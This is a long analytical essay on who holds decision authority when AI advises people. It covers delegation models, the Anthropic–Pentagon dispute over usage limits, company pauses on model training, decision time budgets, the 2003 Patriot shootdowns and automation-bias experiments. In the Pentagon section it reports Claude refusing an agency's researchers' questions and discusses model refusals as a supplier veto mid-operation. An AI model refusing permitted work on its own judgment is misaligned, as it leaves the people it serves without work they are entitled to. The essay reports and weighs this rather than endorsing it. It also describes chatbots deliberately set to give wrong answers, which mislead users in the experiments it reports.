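- B is the value to the superior of her best project;
- E is the probability that she learns enough to choose it herself;
- e is the probability that the subordinate learns enough to recommend the project he prefers;
- α is the share of B that she can expect from his preferred project, so α = 1 means that his choice is as good for her as her own;
- c(E) is what her investigation costs her in time and effort.

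With probability E, the superior knows the options and picks her favourite. If she doesn't know them but the subordinate does, she accepts his recommendation, because choosing blindly could leave her with something much worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

Suppose B is 100, α is 0.5, e is 0.8 and c(E) is 50E². Raising E slightly adds (1−αe)·B, or 60, per unit to her payoff and subtracts 100E per unit, so her best choice is E = 0.6. She then makes the decision herself in 60% of cases, the subordinate in effect makes it in 32%, and nothing happens in 8%. Her payoff is 60 + 16 − 18 = 58.

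If she has six such subordinates and the cost depends on her total effort, she spreads the same effort over all six, so E falls to 0.1 for each. She decides 10% of the cases, the subordinates decide 72%, and nothing happens in the other 18%. Her payoff per subordinate drops to 10 + 36 − 3 = 43. Her formal rights haven't changed, and she can still overrule anyone, but she now signs about seven recommendations for every decision she makes herself.

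This calculation holds the subordinate's effort constant. In the full model, he works harder when his superior is less likely to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organisation always keeps its superiors somewhat overloaded. This extra effort probably doesn't carry over to software, which won't search harder when a commander trusts it. A headquarters that swamps its commanders with machine recommendations may lose control without gaining any initiative.

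In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes sense for a superior to accept a recommendation unchecked only because the subordinate's proposal is never worse for her than doing nothing. They also consider a case in which one option would do her real harm. Even a superior with no information of her own then has some power, because she can refuse to sign until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful option. A commander who can't repeat a target analysis could likewise insist on a recent photograph and a search for schools nearby. This works only if she can verify the evidence quickly and easily.

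In the model, a right to stop is also weaker than a right to approve, because halting a project that the subordinate has started without asking causes a loss. If that loss is 30, the superior will let a project run that is 20 worse than her favourite, although she would have rejected it beforehand. An organisation that moves from approval before action to supervision with veto should therefore expect more errors of moderate size to go through, even if the same person watches just as carefully.

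### When a better AI makes people look less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model by giving the superior's investigation to an AI. E is now the probability that the AI finds the best option for the organisation, and e is the effort of a human employee with his own preferences. The employee gains from his effort only if it changes the outcome. If the AI has the final say, that happens only when the AI finds nothing, so he works less as the AI improves.

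In the simplest worked example, a person works harder when he has the final say than when the AI has it, but in both cases his effort falls as the AI improves. His effort is 1 − E if the AI has the final say and 1 − βE if he does, where E rises as the AI improves and β is his gain from the AI's choice as a share of his gain from his own. If β = 0.5 and E rises from 0.5 to 0.9, his effort falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the AI decides, and from 0.75 to 0.55 when he does.

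An organisation can end up worse off with an AI than without one. Suppose the best option is worth 100, the employee's favourite is worth 80, and he always finds his favourite when working alone. Without an AI, the organisation gets 80. If it lets an AI that succeeds half the time decide, it gets 50 from the AI's successes and 20 from the employee, or 70 in total. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time to beat having no AI, or more than 80% if the employee keeps the final say. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation might sensibly use a less reliable AI than its engineers could build, or one whose suggestions the employee dislikes enough to keep looking for alternatives.

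The model is theoretical and uses no data on real employees. It assumes that everyone knows how reliable the AI is, and that an employee's only reason to check is his own stake in the outcome. An employer can give him another reason by rewarding careful checks. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to motivate people differently when AI does part of their work.

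The basic model also assumes that the AI either finds the best option or reports nothing, so the employee fills gaps and never has to catch an error. This assumption fits oversight badly because an AI can give a confident wrong answer, as the chatbot did when it misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo. With a system like that, a drop in attention probably does more harm than the model implies.

### Deciding in advance

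A superior who will be too busy to make a decision later can make it in advance. Standing orders, rules of engagement and commander's intent are all ways of doing this. Commander's intent is a short statement of what an operation should achieve and why, which lets subordinates act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. Annett and Giordano rely on such advance decisions in their top two levels of autonomy, but warn that people then lose the chance to deliberate at the moment of action. They suggest compulsory human checkpoints at set thresholds, with commanders allowing less autonomy when the risk is high, but report no trial of the idea.

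Each kind of advance decision fails differently when the situation isn't the one its author had in mind. A standing order prescribes an action. If a navy orders its patrol drones to turn back any small boat that comes within 500 metres of a tanker, they will also turn back a fishing boat that approaches for help because its engine is on fire.

Rules of engagement mostly state what troops *may* do. A soldier who is allowed to fire can still hold back, as Ellison did in Kirkuk when he saw the face of the man with the machine gun. Programming a machine to engage every target the rules permit makes firing mandatory where the rules only allow it.

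Commander's intent works better when something unexpected happens. A sailor who knows the aim is to protect merchant shipping will see that driving off a burning fishing boat doesn't serve that aim. But he has to understand the purpose, and two sailors may understand it differently. Engineers usually have to translate the same intent into rules or scores to give it to software, so they must again guess what might happen.

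A target list is also a set of decisions made in advance. Military experts told Albergotti that the compound in Minab was probably on a list the US had compiled over decades. Whoever first listed the compound may well have been right at the time, but later reviewers who didn't compare new satellite images with old ones would have missed the school's wall and separate entrance, and would have had little reason to doubt the entry. An entry would be safer if it recorded the facts it depended on, expired on a fixed date, and named the person to ask when one of those facts changed.

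### A supplier's veto: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit in advance what customers may do with their products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the US military use them, but its terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and the company refused. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion.

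On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor.

The Pentagon and Anthropic seemed to disagree less about the uses of AI than about who could rule them out. In February the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the Pentagon wanted its own officials to decide on such uses, within the law, while Anthropic wanted the limits written into the contract.

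The Pentagon's case is about reliability. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the department's position, argues that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he writes that a company may decline the business, but the department must be able to make demands of a supplier it depends on. The government also had some evidence for its concern. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would violate its terms. The department feared that a refusal during fighting could cost lives.

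Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. His description of the terms is considerably broader than the court's, which includes two prohibitions.

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for openly stating its limits. Gupta (2026) notes in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that the company considers current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic also said the Department of War contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

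Its rival OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon can evidently work with a supplier that sets such limits. The difference may be who judges whether a use breaks them, and whether the supplier can make the model refuse. A contract clause gives the supplier grounds to complain or sue, while a refusal built into the model is a veto that takes effect during the operation.

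The courts have split because the department relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held the designation under one of them unlawful. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim", and she found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two to one. The majority didn't dispute that Anthropic meant well, but held that this law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon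 designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. No decision had appeared by early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, though the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

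The Pentagon has a good point that a commander should not discover a supplier's veto in the middle of an operation. But that is a reason to settle the limits beforehand, which is easier when the supplier states them openly. The table of decision rights could list the uses the supplier excludes, who interprets the exclusions, and how much notice the supplier must give before changing the model.

A customer also has less real authority if it can't switch suppliers. Gupta reported that Pentagon users estimated recertifying systems without Claude could take 12 to 18 months. The department seems to have moved faster. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected in September to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

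### Who may hold back a new model

AI companies have to settle who can stop the training or release of a new model. Management usually decides, with a safety team advising it and a board above it. At OpenAI, a board committee has had the power since 2024 to delay a release until the company addresses its safety concerns. But management briefs the committee on the safety tests, so the committee's chance of knowing enough to decide for itself (E in Aghion and Tirole's model) depends heavily on the people it is supposed to be able to overrule.

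Outside evaluators who work inside the company could give a board, or the public, a second source of information. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Access doesn't give evaluators a veto, but they may still have some authority if they can publish what they find, because a company would then have to explain why it went ahead.

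Later that month Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores its auditor does not break the law.

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to hold back a model, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. According to Fraza's Ukrainian report, *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*, he said that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to strengthen its security and its alignment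 standards. If the work isn't good enough by January, Anthropic may wait longer.

Anthropic therefore decides both when to stop and when to restart, and it has strong reasons to restart. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart and usually six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a company that pauses for even six weeks can lose its position. He wants governments to restrict training or deployment when a model's abilities exceed what the available safeguards can handle, which would also apply to his competitors.

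He also proposes a 14-day wait before a company uses a new frontier model to help build its successor. Two weeks could be enough to catch some problems. But somebody must have access to the model during that time and the right to extend the wait, or it will only delay the company by two weeks.

State authorities can also step in, though usually after the fact. Broadband Breakfast reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November and that the company called the suit unfair. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, such a lawsuit is oversight, not control.

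### Who answers when it goes wrong

The last column of the table is the easiest to fill in unfairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the operator protects the system and the company that built it.

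One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the command to close. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant. Many accounts blamed operator error, although the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position.

Some operators do have time to intervene. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators thought she could probably have prevented the crash if she had watched the road. She was at fault, but Uber had designed a job in which such a lapse was likely. The investigators also criticised the company for weak safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers' inattention.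 Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

Something similar may be happening with Minab. Albergotti's unnamed sources blame people rather than AI, in particular the thousands who gather intelligence and build target lists. They say analysts missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. But it would be unfair to blame the last reviewers without first asking who was responsible for keeping their information current.

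Elish's argument is compatible with holding someone responsible for a failure. If thousands of people are responsible for a target list, no individual has much reason to correct it, and bereaved families have nobody to question. An organisation needs a named decision-maker, preferably one with power over the conditions operators work under. The head of targeting can demand newer images, hire more reviewers or refuse to list a building that nobody has checked recently. A reviewer who has two minutes per target can do none of this, and should answer only for ignoring what was visible in that time.

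Aghion and Tirole cite a related argument by legal scholars about companies, that a superior with direct power to intervene should be liable for harm a subordinate causes, at least when the subordinate can't afford to pay for it. They also describe growing support for matching liability to real authority, so that a director who supervises a few activities would be more liable for each than one who supervises many. This seems fair to a director who could not have known about the harm. But it also gives senior people a reason to take on more than they can check, so a court should ask who chose the workload.

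## Working out how much time there is to decide

The right to approve or stop an action is useful only if its holder can exercise it before the decision window closes. A time budget shows whether that is possible:

detection + display + checking + decision + transmission + effect ≤ decision window

The window closes when the action must have taken effect, so the last useful moment to give an order comes earlier. The terms need separate measurements:

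- Detection runs from the event to the system's first alert. Timing it takes a staged event, such as a test launch, because the system's own log starts only with the alert.
- Display runs from the alert until the operator can read it. Software logs can record both moments.
- Checking runs until the operator has judged whether the output is right. Testers can give operators old cases, some of them false alarms, and record both the time and whether the judgement was correct.
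- Decision runs from the end of the check to the order.
- Transmission runs from the order until it reaches whoever must carry it out. Testers should time it on the radio links that people will have in a crisis.
- Effect runs from then until the action has worked, for example until an interceptor is in the air.

Suppose an air defence crew has 120 seconds from the first sign of a missile until an interceptor must be in the air. Detection takes 25 seconds, display 5, and transmission and launch 30, which leaves 60 for checking and deciding. A 45-second check fits. If the operator must then spend 50 seconds consulting a superior, the crew needs 95 seconds, 35 more than it has. So either the operator must be allowed to fire without asking, or a superior must have decided in advance, for instance that crews may fire at any missile heading for the harbour. Calling the superior during the check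 would just fit, but the superior would hear most of the case before it had been checked, and would have ten seconds to decide.

The average check can fit within the time available even when some checks overrun. If a check takes 30 seconds in four cases out of five and 105 seconds in the fifth, the average is 45 seconds, but one check in five exceeds the 60 seconds available. The slow cases often involve conflicting evidence, where the machine is more likely to be wrong and a check is most useful. Delays also tend to occur together, since jamming that hides a missile from the radar may also disrupt the radio, and an output can be delayed further while it waits in a queue.

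Timing whole exercises is therefore safer than adding up averages. This takes many exercises, because even after 20 without an overrun, the true overrun rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### How long the windows are

The clearest example of a time budget is "launch under attack", in which a country fires its nuclear missiles before the enemy's missiles land. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, missiles from Russia would arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast in perhaps half that time. A satellite detects the launch after about one minute, according to Global Zero (2020), a disarmament group. A 1975 report by the think tank RAND, described by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that American land-based missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

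For an attack from Russia, that leaves roughly 22 minutes, but some of that time passes before the president can decide. Warning crews must first establish that the attack is real, and officers must reach the president and explain the options. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes. Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*. These are all estimates, since nobody has timed a real attack.

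The president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the written policy to 1948. No country had intercontinental missiles then, so the 30-minute deadline that a missile attack imposes can't have been the original reason for giving the president sole authority. That deadline is a good reason not to consult Congress during an attack, but a poor one when the United States is considering using nuclear weapons first and has days to decide.

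A driver taking back control of a partly automated car needs time to grip the wheel and longer to understand the road, which means noticing the other cars, working out what they are doing and anticipating what they will do next. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a policy essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, summarises studies finding that drivers gain hardly any awareness of the situation in less than about three seconds, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. At 120 km/h, a car travels 100 metres in three seconds and about 230 in seven. A sensor in the steering wheel can record when the driver grips it, but a carmaker that times only the grip could count a handover as complete while the driver still doesn't know what is in the next lane. Researchers can test the driver's awareness by pausing a driving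 simulator and asking where the other cars are.

There is no standard figure for how long an organisation has to stop an intrusion into its computer network, so it has to measure its own. It can hire testers to break in, and time how long they take after the first alert to reach something that could not be restored if it were damaged. A trading firm can divide the amount it can afford to lose by the speed at which a faulty program loses money. If it can afford to lose $3 million and the program loses $50,000 a second, the firm has 60 seconds to notice the fault, check it and stop the program.

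| Situation | Decision window | Time for the person deciding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch under attack | About 30 minutes, or perhaps 15 for missiles from nearby submarines | Less than 10 minutes, or 2 to 3 at best | Analysts' estimates |
| Missile defence | Depends on the missile's speed and distance | About one minute in a 2003 case | Official British inquiry |
| Planned strike | Often days or longer | A last review 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Former US officials' description |
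| Fleeting target | Until the target escapes | Whatever detection and transmission leave | Must be measured case by case |
| Network intrusion | Until the intruder does lasting damage | Whatever the alert and the shutdown leave | Test break-ins |
| Automated trading | Bearable loss divided by loss per second | Whatever the alert and the shutdown leave | The firm's own calculation |
| Partly automated car | Until the car reaches the hazard | Little awareness below 3 seconds, gains up to about 7 | Driver studies, summarised by an advocacy group |

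### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The missile defence figure in the table comes from one of two cases in which American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based system that intercepts missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator has to approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto shots. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, and the army asked his laboratory to study the shootdowns.

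On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the official inquiry, says the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage.

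A minute was enough time to refuse to fire, but the crew had few ways to find out what was coming towards them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its airmen didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

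Training also made the crew less likely to refuse, because the army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

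Eleven days later, near Karbala, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, another battery did too. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. The operators had spent some of their few seconds on confirmation, but agreement between similar systems is weak evidence if they can all make the same mistake.

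Hawley gives a different account of the order. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before any shot. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18. Hawley says an army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

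The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. The board said that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to these conditions, and called for more operator control.

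Extra time helps only if someone uses it. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. A Navy investigation, reported in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Only an almost immediate order could have saved the first jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. But the ship could have fired again within those five minutes, and it had already targeted a third jet.

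### Ways to gain time

Earlier warning gives people more time to decide. Early American warning radars gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive, whereas a satellite that detects the launch within a minute gives almost half an hour. But early signs are less certain. A hot plume shows that something has taken off before anyone can be sure where it will land. Acting on the first sign leads to more false alarms, but waiting for a second sensor to confirm it uses up some of the time gained.

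A reversible first step lets people start acting before they are sure. In a crisis, bombers can leave their bases early and still turn back, unlike launched missiles. This protects the bombers and lets the president put off the decision to attack. But an enemy who sees them take off may think an attack has begun, which would leave his own commanders with less time to decide.

Sometimes an organisation can remove the deadline. American missile submarines might well survive a first strike, so a president could wait to see whether an attack was real and still respond. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. If the warning is true, however, waiting means that the first missiles will land before the president responds. Supporters of keeping the option to launch under attack argue that it strengthens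 deterrence and that a president can always choose not to use it. Critics point to several false warnings during the Cold War. Being able to wait makes a false warning less dangerous, but a president with a few minutes to decide may not choose to wait.

A holding action keeps a system from acting while people check again. The Patriot standby order was a holding action, and in Hawley's account it failed because ending the hold also allowed the system to fire. The order to get ready should therefore be separate from the order to fire, and crews should practise both. Holding fire also delays the response by seconds when the missile is real.

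After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. This added a decision that Hawley says there is often too little time to make. He thinks the change effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out whether the Air Force could have answered a request to fire in time.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a forced delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive it, and it wouldn't apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets or shells. The group bases the figure partly on the studies of drivers, but an officer assessing a target has different things to understand than a driver looking at a road. It also says the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry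 found about a minute. Five seconds would have done little for the operator without better information. A forced delay may still prevent a reflexive click, but it can't replace a check that takes 45 seconds.

Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, prefer that an operator approve an action beforehand rather than have only a veto, except when there is almost no time, because approval keeps the operator involved. Requiring approval gives more protection than a fixed delay because the action can't go ahead while the operator is still checking. But the organisation then needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

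Work done before a crisis often gains the most time. The Patriot crew could have checked the Tornado better if the missing codes had been loaded and the link to headquarters had worked. Narrower criteria might have prevented the alarm. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures take staff time and need updating whenever the threat or the flight routes change.

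Preparation can also narrow a choice before the person responsible sees it. The suitcase that a military aide carries for the president reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans, which saves time but limits the options ready to use. According to Knight-Boyle, the first full memo that Harry Truman read about the atomic bomb, in April 1945, already assumed that the United States would use it against Japan, although Truman could still have refused. Whoever prepares such plans should include the option to wait, and let the decision-maker question them well before a crisis.

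### Whether faster AI leaves more time to think

One argument for military AI is that machines can do the routine work faster and leave commanders more time to think. In the air defence example, if software cuts detection from 25 seconds to 10, the crew has 75 seconds to check and decide instead of 60. That still isn't enough for the 45-second check followed by the 50-second consultation, but the extra 15 seconds are useful to the operator.

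The crew keeps those 15 seconds because the missile's flight sets the deadline. In a planned attack, the attacking side has more control over the deadline and can use the saved time for more attacks. Suppose a targeting team needs 40 minutes to prepare a target and 20 to check it, so it completes one an hour. If software cuts preparation to 10 minutes, the team could spend 50 minutes checking each target, or keep the 20-minute check and complete two an hour. If its commander demands three an hour, only 10 minutes remain for each check, half as long as before.

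Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns that faster threat detection pushes commanders to act faster than their experience or normal procedures allow. An opinion essay on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief says cheap drones and AI have cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from days to minutes. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds, day and night. People still validate the targets, but the essay questions how long they can do so properly at that volume. It proposes reserving human approval for slower, high-stakes decisions and letting interceptor drones fire without a person approving each shot.

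These accounts are better evidence of a faster pace than of worse decisions. The intelligence officials who spoke to CNN after the false report on the Chinese ship also described pressure to produce and share work faster. A headquarters could test the claim on its own staff by recording how many targets they handle and how long they spend checking each one, before and after the software arrives. If staff handle more targets but spend no more time checking each one, the commanders haven't gained time to think.

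Commanders are more likely to have time to check targets if someone reserves it, for example by setting a minimum checking time per target or a limit on targets per shift. The objection that an enemy without such limits will act first is much weaker for a planned strike on a building than for defence against incoming missiles.

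## Judging machine advice under time pressure

Many people accept what a machine tells them even when they have time to check it and are free to disagree. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people follow a chatbot that is wrong. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial was one person's attempt at one puzzle.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

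Each participant tried seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult or ignore a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer on randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest, always with a short explanation.

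The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The others consulted one on slightly more than half of their puzzles, and followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all their puzzles, including those where they didn't consult it, they solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

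The 79.8% figure somewhat overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of on their own, so some participants would have given it anyway, and those who asked for help may have been the ones who were stuck. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. By that measure, wrong advice eliminated about three in ten of the correct answers people would otherwise have given. In the three experiments combined, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of trials, rejected it and found the right answer in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%.

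The chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who had it rated their confidence at 77 on average, compared with 65 for those who didn't. Participants who got more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on operators to flag the cases they are unsure about. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect that occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

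In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on a puzzle they solved without the chatbot. But people followed wrong advice almost as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). The limit mainly seems to have left people who doubted the advice with too little time to work out the right answer. In the combined data, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than people without time pressure. Still, following the chatbot was often sensible, because when it was right, participants who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles within 30 seconds.

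The third experiment tested whether people judge advice better when they have a reason to. Of 450 online participants, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of all advice. But they still followed most of the wrong answers, and they solved only 45.5% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without it. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

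### Missed cues and wrongly followed ones

Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored the instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and they did worse than students without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report, which psychologists call errors of omission. They also followed its instructions when reliable instruments contradicted it, which are called errors of commission. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes a passage from Skitka and colleagues saying that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

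Most of the newer experiments measure only errors of commission, because it is easy to show people a wrong recommendation and count who follows it. Researchers know much less about how often operators miss something because the machine did not flag it.

In a national security study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

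Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI working together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This shortfall tended to be largest in tasks that required a decision, and teams did better when creating something, such as a text. The team usually outperformed the person alone if the person was better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI's advice is wrong.

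Teams can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so requiring doctors to be more sceptical of its advice would be unlikely to have improved their diagnoses.

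### Cadets and clinicians

Results from volunteers solving puzzles may apply poorly to officers or doctors, who have training and something at stake. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, therefore gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the nine-country experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which could be wrong, and were allowed to change their answer.

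The cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of the trials that counted, and the civilians in 9.0%, but those trials include the ones in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. These rates are far below Shaw and Nave's, but they include only switches to the wrong answer, and everyone had committed to an answer before seeing the advice.

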